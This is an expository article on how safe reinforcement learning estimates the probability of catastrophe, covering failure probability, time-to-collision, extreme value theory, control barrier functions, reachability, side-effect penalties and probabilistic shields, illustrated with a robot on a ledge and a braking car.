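# Hand-designed and learned estimates of catastrophe probability in agent training

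## What is being estimated when a learning agent might cause a catastrophe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, adjusting its behavior according to the rewards it receives. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn this way when some of its errors could cause irreversible damage. A common solution is to add a second component that screens the agent's actions by estimating how likely each one is to lead to a catastrophe. Engineers can write the estimate as a formula, calculate it using a model of the environment, or train it on records of past failures. These methods produce different kinds of numbers and fail in different ways.

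At each step the agent observes a state (for a walking robot, its position, speed and joint angles) and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. Many tasks are episodic. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, explains that the interaction stops once the system enters a terminal state, and a new episode may then begin from a fresh starting point. A simulator is easy to reset, but if a physical robot falls down a stairwell, someone has to carry it back up, and it may no longer work.

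An agent that learns by trial and error has to take some actions that look poor given what it knows, because it has no other way to find out what they do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that common exploration rules either pick actions at random or treat untried ones optimistically, and so do nothing to avoid dangerous ones. This hardly matters in an Atari game, but in the real world a bad action can destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave.

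*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Trying an action therefore risks permanent low reward, but avoiding it could mean missing permanent high reward. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without some further assumption. Most of learning theory assumes that the agent can make up for any error by doing well later, but that assumption fails when an error is irreversible, as when a car crashes. The remaining options are to give the agent knowledge of the danger beforehand or to let it ask for help.

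Recent experiments show how much depends on the assumption that errors are recoverable. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, had a simulated robot arm learn to reposition objects on a table, with nobody to put fallen objects back. As they moved the goals closer to the table edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with the object permanently out of reach. In a simpler navigation task with a trap, agents trained with two safety methods (Recovery RL and SAC-Lagrangian) also fell in more often as the trap grew. MoReFree, which plans with a learned model of the environment, produced a final policy that avoided the trap every time, but its agent had been caught repeatedly while exploring.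 A safe final policy is therefore not enough to prevent a catastrophe, meaning a failure that nobody can undo and that must not happen even once, because the agent may cause one during training.

### The argument of 2016

Engineers often deal with this by hand. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot helicopter programmed to override its policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. They granted that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in far more ways, and for such cases they wrote that "hard-coding against every possible failure is unlikely to be feasible". They did not test this argument experimentally, and how far it holds depends on the domain. But it shaped a lot of later work, which starts from the premise that dangers nobody can list have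 to be estimated.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of that paper, described a simpler version of the problem in the same year. Suppose an oracle, such as a team of human reviewers, can read a transcript of everything the agent observed and did and mark it as catastrophic or not. Developers may consult the oracle on real or invented transcripts before the agent acts, but not while it is acting, because there is no time. One catastrophic transcript in the real environment counts as outright failure. Developers can then describe a training method by two numbers, the probability of that failure and the reward the agent earns if it does not occur.

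The problem is solvable in principle with unlimited consultations. The developers search all possible environments for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add that transcript to the training data with a bad reward, and repeat until the search finds none. The search takes exponential time, so Christiano proposed training a second AI to look for such environments, but doubted that this would be enough alone. The model also relies on the strong assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A human reviewer may also fail to recognise the catastrophe in a transcript from a very capable agent.

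Still, the model separates two tasks that are easy to confuse: recognising a catastrophe in a finished transcript, and predicting one from a proposed action before the agent takes it. A safety estimate has to do the second, which is usually much harder.

### Failure probability

The quantity to predict is the failure probability of an action. It is the chance that the agent reaches a catastrophe within a stated number of steps (the horizon), given the present state, the action, and the policy that the agent follows afterwards. For a state s, an action a, a policy π and a horizon of H steps:

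F(s, a) = P(catastrophe within H steps | start in s, take a, then follow π)

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; first appeared in 2005) defined the risk of a state as the probability that a policy started there ends in an error state, with no limit on the number of steps. Geibel and Wysotzki noted that this risk depends on the actions the policy chooses, except in states where the episode is already over.

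The danger of a state depends strongly on how the agent will act from there, so we can't say how dangerous the state is without specifying that behavior. For example, suppose a robot must take ten steps beside a drop. It slips over the edge with probability 0.05 on each fast step and 0.001 on each slow step, and each slip is independent of the others. The robot survives ten fast steps with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so it falls with probability about 0.40. If it takes ten slow steps from the same starting state, it falls with probability about 0.01.

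The same holds for a single action. Here is the failure probability of the first step, over the whole crossing, for each way of taking the other nine:

| First step | Nine fast steps follow | Nine slow steps follow |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.059 |
| Slow | 0.37 | 0.010 |

A robot that takes a slow first step and then runs is about six times as dangerous as one that takes a fast first step and then slows down.

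The chance of catastrophe also depends on the horizon, because the chance of surviving a run is the product of the chances of surviving each step. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make the agent's objective the product, over all steps, of its chances of avoiding catastrophe. One slow crossing, with a 0.01 chance of a fall, looks safe enough. But a hundred slow crossings, a very modest amount of training, contain a thousand slow steps, and the chance of at least one fall is then 0.63. If the risk per step never drops below some fixed positive amount, and nobody resets the agent, a fall becomes certain in the long run.

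### Three kinds of estimate

The people building the robot would have the figures above only if somebody had measured the slip rates. Otherwise, what they can have depends on what they start with.

Engineers can use their judgement to write a hand-designed risk function, a formula that maps a state, or a state and an action, to a risk score. For the robot, it might be speed divided by distance from the edge. It works from the first minute of training, before anyone has recorded a fall. But the score is not a probability. If the robot doubles its speed, this formula doubles the score, even if the real chance of a slip rises fiftyfold. The formula also leaves out the policy, so a given step gets the same score whether the robot is about to run or creep. Barrier functions belong to the same family. They are non-negative on a safe set and let engineers reject actions that would lead out of it.

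A shield needs more, namely an explicit model of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. A computer can then calculate the risk by a technique called model checking. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) computes, for every state, a close upper bound on the lowest probability that any policy could achieve of ever reaching an unsafe state. For the robot at the start of its crossing, that lowest probability is 0.01, the figure for ten slow steps. This is a real probability, backed by a proof, but the proof is about the model. If the ledge is wet and a fast step actually slips with probability 0.10, the shield will still calculate correctly, but from the wrong slip probability.

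The third kind, the safety critic, is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts the failure probability of an action. It learns from recorded failures and near-failures, so it needs no formula for danger and no model. The version that Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning to be Safe* requires a signal that marks a state as unsafe, such as "the robot has fallen", and a practice environment in which failures are tolerable. It learns by a recursive rule, the failure Bellman equation, which carries the estimated risk back from a failure to the steps that led to it. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal, while acting, must fail a few times. For true catastrophes, the records therefore have to come from somewhere else. Srinivasan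 and colleagues suggest simulation, slow-moving robots, sessions with a human present, and existing data on incidents such as car accidents.

### What engineers do with the estimate

The most direct use of an estimate is to block actions. A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it if the estimate is too high, whichever kind of estimate it uses. Some limits require checking every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) mentions the torque limits of robot arms, where exceeding the limit once can cause irreversible damage. Srinivasan and colleagues give zero probability to any action whose estimated failure probability exceeds a threshold, and the agent samples from the remaining actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues let the policy propose up to 100 actions until one passes. If none passes, the agent takes the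 action with the lowest estimate despite its being over the threshold, so this filter lowers the risk but does not cap it.

A second use is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent learns to prefer safer actions. Suppose a fast step earns the robot one point more than a slow step. Ignoring the later rewards that a fall would cut off, the robot earns more on average by running if the penalty for a fall is less than about 20 points, because the extra 0.049 chance of slipping then reduces its expected reward by less than one point. Geibel and Wysotzki objected to relying on a large penalty for disasters because it leaves the actual risk unknown. The designer sets the penalty and finds out later how often the agent incurs it. Penalties can also be combined with blocking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes the common practice of penalizing the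 agent each time the filter intervenes, often by the squared distance between the proposed action and its safe replacement. Without such a penalty, the agent may have little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions.

The estimate can also constrain the policy update, the step in which training changes the agent's policy. The designer sets a limit on failure probability, and the algorithm searches for the most rewarding policy within it. With a limit of 0.1 for the whole crossing, the robot can take one fast step and nine slow ones (0.059), but two fast steps and eight slow ones would exceed the limit (0.105). In practice, constraints differ little from penalties. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a standard method turns the constraint into a penalty whose weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also require each new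 policy to stay close to the last one, since an estimate made for the old policy is of little use for a very different one.

### Misses and false alarms

Once there is a threshold, an estimate can miss a dangerous action by judging it safe, or raise a false alarm by judging a safe action dangerous. Both errors can occur in the robot example even when the slip rates are correct. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a safety critic is trained on records of a robot that always ran. The critic will assign a slow first step a catastrophe probability of 0.37 and block it, although the step is safe if the robot keeps walking slowly. Srinivasan and colleagues encountered this problem. Data from early, reckless policies can make cautious actions look unsafe because risky actions followed them. They therefore train the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic already constrains.

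Suppose the estimate assumes that the robot will take only slow steps after the current one. A fast first step then has an estimated risk of 0.059, which is low enough to be allowed. The same is true of a fast second and third step, because each estimate assumes that the robot will slow down afterwards. Since the robot never slows down, the whole crossing fails with probability 0.40. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this by attaching a risk allowance to each state, which the agent uses up as it goes.

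Misses cost far more than false alarms when the failure is a catastrophe, and this is the case for a conservative estimate, one that deliberately states too much risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train their critic to do so. The price is more false alarms, and a robot that refuses every step is safe and useless. (Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is a separate matter: a filter can sort every action correctly with numbers that are badly off.)

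Both kinds of error are hard to detect from experience. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that we can observe whether a catastrophe occurred, but not how probable it was. A robot that runs the whole way across avoids catastrophe six times in ten, and each success looks like evidence that the filter should have allowed the run. False alarms produce even less evidence, because the robot never takes the step that the filter blocked.

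## How do hand-designed risk functions work?

Many hand-designed risk functions come from road safety and control engineering, where people have long had to judge risk with few accidents to learn from. A car moving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead can illustrate several of these functions.

### Time-to-collision

Time-to-collision is the time left before two road users hit each other if neither changes speed or course. When one vehicle is behind another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so the car in the example has 20/10 = 2 seconds. de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023), in *PRISMA*, note that the measure only makes sense while the two are approaching each other. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, recommend this gap-based version for rear-end conflicts on straight roads. For crossing and turning traffic,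 they prefer a two-dimensional version, which predicts where each vehicle's outline will be and finds when the outlines first overlap.

The designer needs only a way to measure gap and speed, and a threshold below which an encounter counts as dangerous. But researchers don't agree on the threshold. Salah and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as a common choice. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, sets the limit for "unsafe" at 0.5 seconds and for a near miss at 1 second. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) treats anything under 4 seconds as a concern. The car in the example, at 2 seconds, is a concern only by the 4-second standard.

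A better threshold would not turn the score into a probability. It runs from zero to infinity, and nothing in the calculation reflects how often such encounters end in a crash. It also ignores what the car can do about the obstacle. Here are three cases with the same time-to-collision:

| Gap | Speed | Time-to-collision | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 2 s | 0.25 m/s² |
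| 20 m | 10 m/s | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 30 m/s | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² |

The first car needs only light braking, while the third needs an emergency stop on a good road. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, note that countless encounters below 1.5 seconds end without a crash. They consider measures of this type reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for quantifying absolute risk. Judging by the table, even the ranking is reliable only among encounters at similar speeds. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) attributes the problem to the assumptions built into such measures, which largely determine their outputs, and to the lack of direct calibration against collisions.

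### From near misses to crash probabilities

Some road-safety researchers try to convert these scores into probabilities with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the rarest values in a data set. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record. Road-safety researchers similarly use near misses to estimate the probability of a crash, even when their data contain no crashes.

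The researchers record the smallest time-to-collision in each encounter and reverse its sign, so that larger values are worse and a crash is at zero or above. They then keep only the extremes, either by dividing the record into blocks, such as single overtaking maneuvers, and taking the worst value in each, or by taking every value beyond a threshold. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) favors blocks for dense traffic data, because the threshold method's results depend heavily on the threshold and the method requires first separating out near misses that belong to the same event.

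With the threshold method, the next step is to fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution, as in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026). It gives the chance that an encounter already past the threshold goes at least y further:

P(excess ≥ y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the spread and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. The probability of a crash is the share of encounters that pass the threshold, multiplied by the chance that such an encounter also reaches the crash boundary.

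Suppose that 2% of encounters fall below 1.5 seconds and that σ is 0.3 seconds. A crash then requires an excess of 1.5 seconds. If ξ is 0.2, about 6 encounters in 10,000 end in a crash. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ) and the figure is about 1 in 10,000. If ξ is −0.2, the tail stops exactly at the boundary and the calculated risk is zero. The data may not show which value of ξ is right. Out of fifty encounters below 1.5 seconds, the three curves predict that about 4, 2 and 0 fall below half a second, and chance could easily hide differences this small.

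The extrapolation can go far beyond the observed data. *Extreme Value Analysis*, a chapter published by the US National Academies Press, uses 117 drives by 43 people along 2.3 miles of freeway in Michigan. For each drive, the researchers took the smallest "time to edge crossing", the time the car would have needed to leave the road. No car left the road, but from a curve fitted to these times the researchers estimated one departure in about 2 million drives, or one a month at that road's traffic. They called their data "quite sparse" and did not regard the calculation as definitive.

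The estimates assume that the process is smooth enough for the pattern among observed values to continue into the unobserved ones, as Cavadas, Lima Azevedo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*. The extreme events should also be independent of one another, which is doubtful when the same 43 people make 117 drives. Li and colleagues object that the assumptions about the shape of the tail are strong and hard to verify. In *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn that an arbitrary threshold can bias the result. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017) found that the conclusions also depend significantly on the measure of closeness used. The estimates can still be reasonable, as Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) found for rear-end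 collisions in a field test of 250,000 km, reported in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*.

*A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the estimated risk can depend on the choice of curve. Kalantari and colleagues fitted four models to 2,348 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, from four hours of video at a crossing in Athens, and got risks of 0.069, 0.021, 0.021 and 0.006 per encounter. None of these can be the probability of an actual collision, since even the lowest would mean about 14 collisions in four hours, and the site has roughly one every two years. They define the risk as the chance that time-to-collision reaches a "crash-relevant severity level", and they need a separate calibration step to convert it into crashes per year.

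de Gelder and colleagues note that the fitted curve doesn't account for changes in how the driver behaves, which is a further difficulty for a learning agent. Cavadas and colleagues found that who is driving matters, since adding the driver's gender to their model improved its fit for overtaking in a driving simulator. Training deliberately changes an agent's behavior far more than that, so a curve fitted to last week's near misses may not describe the current policy.

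### Barrier functions

With a barrier function, engineers give up on estimating how often things go wrong and check whether the agent can still avoid the accident. Suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s². From 10 m/s it stops in 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m, and since the gap is 20 m, it has a margin of 10 m. A suitable barrier function is therefore

h = gap − speed²/10

All three cars in the table have the same time-to-collision score, but their margins differ. The slow car has a margin of 1.9 m. The fast one has a margin of −30 m, so it cannot avoid crashing.

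The filter has to keep h from becoming negative. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard condition for a system that acts in discrete steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

The designer picks a number η, above 0 and at most 1, which limits the share of the margin the agent may use up in one step. If h starts at zero or above and every step meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

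With half-second steps and η = 0.1, the car must still have a margin of at least 9 m after the next step. Coasting would leave it with 5 m, and full braking would leave it with 10 m. At each step the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed:

minimize (executed action − proposed action)², subject to the condition on h and the limits of the actuators

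If the agent proposes to coast, the filter brakes at about 3.9 m/s², which leaves a margin of exactly 9 m. If the agent proposes to brake at 4.5 m/s², the filter changes nothing. A larger η makes the filter more permissive. At η = 0.5, the filter just allows coasting. At η = 1, the agent could accelerate at about 4 m/s² and use up its margin in half a second. It would then have to brake at full strength until it stopped just short of the obstacle.

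The number h measures spare room in meters if the designer's physics is right. The designer has to know where the danger is, how the system moves and how strong its brakes are. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², this filter will still let it come within 10 m of the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. Kushwaha and Biron therefore require extra margin to absorb model errors. Their guarantee for a step holds only if the error stays within that margin and the filter finds an action that fully meets the condition.

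### High-order barriers and weak actuators

The car was an easy case because its stopping distance has a simple formula. A drone's ability to stop also depends on its tilt and how fast it is rotating, so a good formula is much harder to write. Distance alone is a poor barrier because braking changes the speed immediately but the gap only later. With h equal to the gap and η = 0.1, the car would need a gap of 18 m after half a second, but even full braking would leave only 15.6 m.

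High-order barriers get around the delay by combining the distance with its rate of change. For the car, the combination is

ψ = α × gap − speed

and the filter requires that ψ never shrink faster than γ × ψ per second. The designer sets α and γ, the gains, by hand. In this simple case α turns out to be a time-to-collision threshold in another form, because ψ is positive exactly when gap/speed is greater than 1/α. The condition works out as a minimum level of braking, (α + γ) × speed − α × γ × gap. With γ = 0.6, the filter demands the following:

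| α | Equivalent threshold | Braking required, 20 m at 10 m/s | Braking required, 60 m at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 s | 5 m/s² | 15 m/s² |
| 1 | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 12 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| 4 | 0.25 s | none | none |

The brakes can deliver 5 m/s², so every setting works for the slower car. For the faster car, the first three settings require more braking than that, so the optimization problem has no solution. The last setting requires no braking yet, although the car needs 90 m to stop and has only 60 m. The filter will let the car drive on, then require more braking than the brakes can deliver when it gets closer.

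Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, stress this weakness: the designer chooses the function and the gains, and nothing guarantees that the actuators can satisfy the resulting condition. They tried the same four values of α, with a barrier based on squared distance, on simulated vehicles that started close to an obstacle and were moving towards it. For an aircraft moving in a vertical plane, the barrier with α = 0.5 classed none of 288 starts as safe. With α = 4 it classed 235 as safe, and 84 of those ended in a collision. For a simpler vehicle that can accelerate directly in any direction, α = 4 was the best setting, with 205 starts classed as safe and no collisions among them. The right gain thus depends on the vehicle, and a setting that is excellent for one can be dangerous for another. (A barrier that they trained from simulated examples had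 no collisions from the starts it classed as safe.)

Engineers often add slack, a term that lets the filter violate the condition for a large penalty. Kushwaha and Biron set the penalty so that the filter uses slack only when it cannot meet the condition. Slack keeps the problem solvable, but the guarantee does not hold for any step that needs it. They also suggest a check before training, which divides the largest change the actuators can make to the barrier in one step by the margin for model error and treats a ratio below 2 as a warning. The cut-off is rough, since one of their tasks worked at 1.38 and another failed at 0.91.

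### Computing the largest safe set

In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, designers specify which states are unsafe, how the system moves and what its actuators can do, instead of setting gains by hand. A computer then calculates every state from which some sequence of actions avoids the unsafe states forever.

The computer works on a grid of states, where each point starts with the system's present distance from the danger. It repeatedly replaces each value with the smaller of two numbers: the present distance, and the best value that any available action can lead to in the next step. When the values stop changing, each one is the closest the system will ever come to the danger if it acts as well as possible. The points with non-negative values form the largest safe set. A barrier function that allowed more states would include some from which an accident is unavoidable. For the braking car,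 the boundary of the set is the stopping distance, so the computer would recover the curve gap = speed²/10, up to the resolution of the grid.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Bhave and Khound computed a safe set of this kind for their simplest vehicle using 81 points along each of three variables, or about 530,000 points. Their quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has twelve state variables, so the same resolution would require about 8 × 10²² points. Neural networks can approximate the values for larger systems, but without a formal guarantee.

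Like the margin in a barrier function, the result describes what the best possible driver could do. A car with 10 m to spare is still certain to crash if its policy never brakes. The safe set becomes useful once a filter can override the agent at the boundary, because the car then behaves there as if it had a good driver.

### The robot on the ledge

None of these methods works well for the robot from the previous section, which takes ten steps beside a drop and slips over the edge with probability 0.05 on a fast step and 0.001 on a slow one. Suppose engineers score each step as 1 divided by the distance to the edge in meters. Every step taken half a meter from the edge then scores 2, whether it is fast or slow. The fast crossing ends in a fall 40% of the time and the slow one 1% of the time, but because their scores are the same, the filter either blocks both or allows both, wherever the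 threshold is set.

Time-to-collision doesn't help here, because the robot walks parallel to the edge and its closing speed is zero. A barrier function that keeps the robot at least 0.3 m from the edge doesn't help either. Its value stays at 0.2 m throughout, so the condition always holds and the filter never intervenes, even though the crossing fails two times in five. With Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the designers can include slips as a disturbance, but the method assumes the worst at every step and ignores the fiftyfold difference in probability between the two paces. If a slip is possible at either pace, it rates both as unsafe, and if the designers leave slips out, it rates both as safe.

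Engineers could add speed to the score, as in the earlier formula of speed divided by distance. But to weight speed properly they would need the slip rates, and with those they could calculate the failure probability directly, without a score.

### Penalties for lost options

In the methods described so far, the designer has to name the accident. Irreversibility penalties are meant to avoid this. They are based on the idea that very different disasters leave the agent unable to do things it could do before. A designer can penalize that loss without listing what might cause it. The penalties usually change the agent's reward and do not block actions.

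Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare the agent's state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Their penalty is

d(state, baseline) = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(state, x), 0)

where R(y, x) measures how easily the agent can get from y to x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between it falls with the number of steps needed. Take a room with two positions for the agent and a vase that is either intact or broken, which makes four states, and ignore the discount for extra steps. If the agent walks across the room, it can still reach all four states and the penalty is zero. If it breaks the vase, it loses the two states in which the vase is intact, and the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5.

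Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measures lost options by goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards that have nothing to do with the task, and the agent receives

R(s, a) − (λ/Z) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the amount of auxiliary reward i the agent could collect in the long run by taking action a now and pursuing that reward from then on. λ weights the penalty and Z rescales it. Because of the absolute value, the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more able to collect these rewards, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards made agents more careful in small grid worlds.

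The number is a share of reachable states in one formula and a change in attainable reward in the other. Neither measures harm. A broken vase and a broken leg cost the same if they close off equally many states. The designer also still has to supply some knowledge, above all an action that counts as doing nothing and is harmless. For the car, doing nothing means coasting. At the last moment when full braking would still save it, coasting into the obstacle carries no penalty under either formula, since it is the baseline. Attainable utility preservation would even penalize braking, because braking changes what the car can still achieve. (Agents can find other loopholes in the choice of baseline.)

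Standing still on the ledge is harmless, so attainable utility preservation can penalize steps in proportion to their risk of a fall, which the distance score could not do. Suppose the robot could collect 100 points of some auxiliary reward as long as it stays on the ledge, and none after a fall. Standing still preserves all 100, a slow step lowers the expected total to 99.9, and a fast step lowers it to 95. Before scaling, the penalties are 0.1 and 5, the same ratio as the slip rates. Those rates enter the formula through the Q-values, which the agent usually has to learn from experience, and a robot that has never slipped has no reason to expect a fast step to lower its reward.

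## How does a shield compute which actions are too dangerous?

Engineers may know enough about a ledge to build the model that a shield needs, even if the robot has never slipped and so has no data on slipping. The first shields for learning agents blocked every action that could lead to a violation. Later ones calculate how likely a violation is and let the agent take some risk.

### From a requirement to a game

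*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. The agent controls the inflow valve and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and 0 to 1 liters per second flow out. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

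They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with statements about time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so XX refers to the step after next. With one-second steps, the requirements include:

G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

The last line requires a valve that is open now and closed at the next step to stay closed for two more steps. (A fourth line sets the same rule for opening.) Software translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that follows the run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the agent breaks a requirement.

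The shield also needs an abstraction, a simplified model that lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. The tank gains 0 to 2 liters per second with the valve open and loses 0 to 1 with it closed. The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use, which affects the reward but not safety.

Combining the automaton with the abstraction gives a game with 602 states. The agent chooses the valve setting, the environment chooses any flow that the abstraction permits, and the agent loses if the game reaches an error state. To solve the game, a computer starts with the set of all states that are not errors. It removes every state in which the environment can force the game out of the set whatever the agent does, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. The remaining states are the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield allows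 an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in this region.

For example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, in which 6 liters may flow in and none out, so a tank at 94 liters could overflow. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 liters, because the tank could lose 3 liters in three seconds with the valve closed.

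Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation and blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would leave the agent with no sure way to avoid a violation. Both results require the abstraction to cover everything the real environment can do. If the inflow ever reached 3 liters per second, the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

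A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, in which case the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. A post-posed shield works even with a finished policy that was not designed for one.

When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, its designers can either punish the agent for proposing that action or assign the action the reward its replacement earned. Even with punishment, the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training under both options.

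The experiments tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and a water tank. Each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface, and the score stayed about the same. These were small problems, and in the grid worlds the shield's abstract model of the environment was exact, so the experiments don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

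This kind of shield is of little use on the ledge. The robot can slip at either pace, so only standing still rules out a fall. If the robot has to cross, the game has no winning strategy, so no such shield exists.

### Probabilistic shields and δ

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of possible outcomes with a model that gives their probabilities. For each action, a model checker then calculates the lowest failure probability the agent can still achieve after taking it.

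The calculation can start at the robot's last step and work backwards. On that step, the failure probability is 0.001 if the robot moves slowly and 0.05 if it moves fast, so the lowest achievable probability is 0.001. With two steps left, a slow step gives 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.002, and a fast one gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. Continuing back to the start of the crossing gives 0.010 for a slow first step and 0.059 for a fast one.

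The shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Jansen and colleagues introduce δ as a limit on how much an action may increase the risk, but the formal rule is a ratio. An action passes if it is at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything does.

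For the first step of the crossing, the ratio is 0.00996/0.0585, or about 0.17. The shield therefore allows a fast first step if δ is 0.17 or less, and blocks it if δ is higher. Here is what happens over the whole crossing if the robot runs whenever the shield lets it:

| δ | Fast steps allowed | Failure probability of the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.010 |
| 0.17 | the first | 0.059 |
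| 0.1 | the first five | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | the first eight | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | all ten | 0.40 |

The rule gets stricter as the robot nears the end, although every fast step adds about the same risk. With less of the crossing left, the safest option becomes safer, so a fast step is riskier by comparison. On the last step the ratio is only 0.02. For the same reason, the rule is useless if the robot can also stand still. The safest action then has no risk, so any δ above zero blocks even a slow step.

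Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because in some states every action is dangerous. A fixed limit could block every action in those states, but a relative rule always permits the safest one.

They tested the shield on Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They first estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. Since the dots affect the score but not the danger, they left them out of the safety model, which cut one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The model checker looked ten steps ahead. These are the results over 300 training games:

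| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

A game ends when the agent collects every dot or is caught, so a ghost still caught the shielded agent in 16% of games in the easiest maze. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, the success rate rose from 16% without a shield to 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. The shield clearly helped an inexperienced agent survive, but these results don't put a bound on the failure rate.

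### Limiting the total risk

The shield can't provide such a bound because each of its estimates assumes that the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. The same assumption let the robot run the whole way in the earlier example. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They considered assuming the worst about later choices instead, but a shield built that way may block too many actions or leave the agent with no allowed actions.

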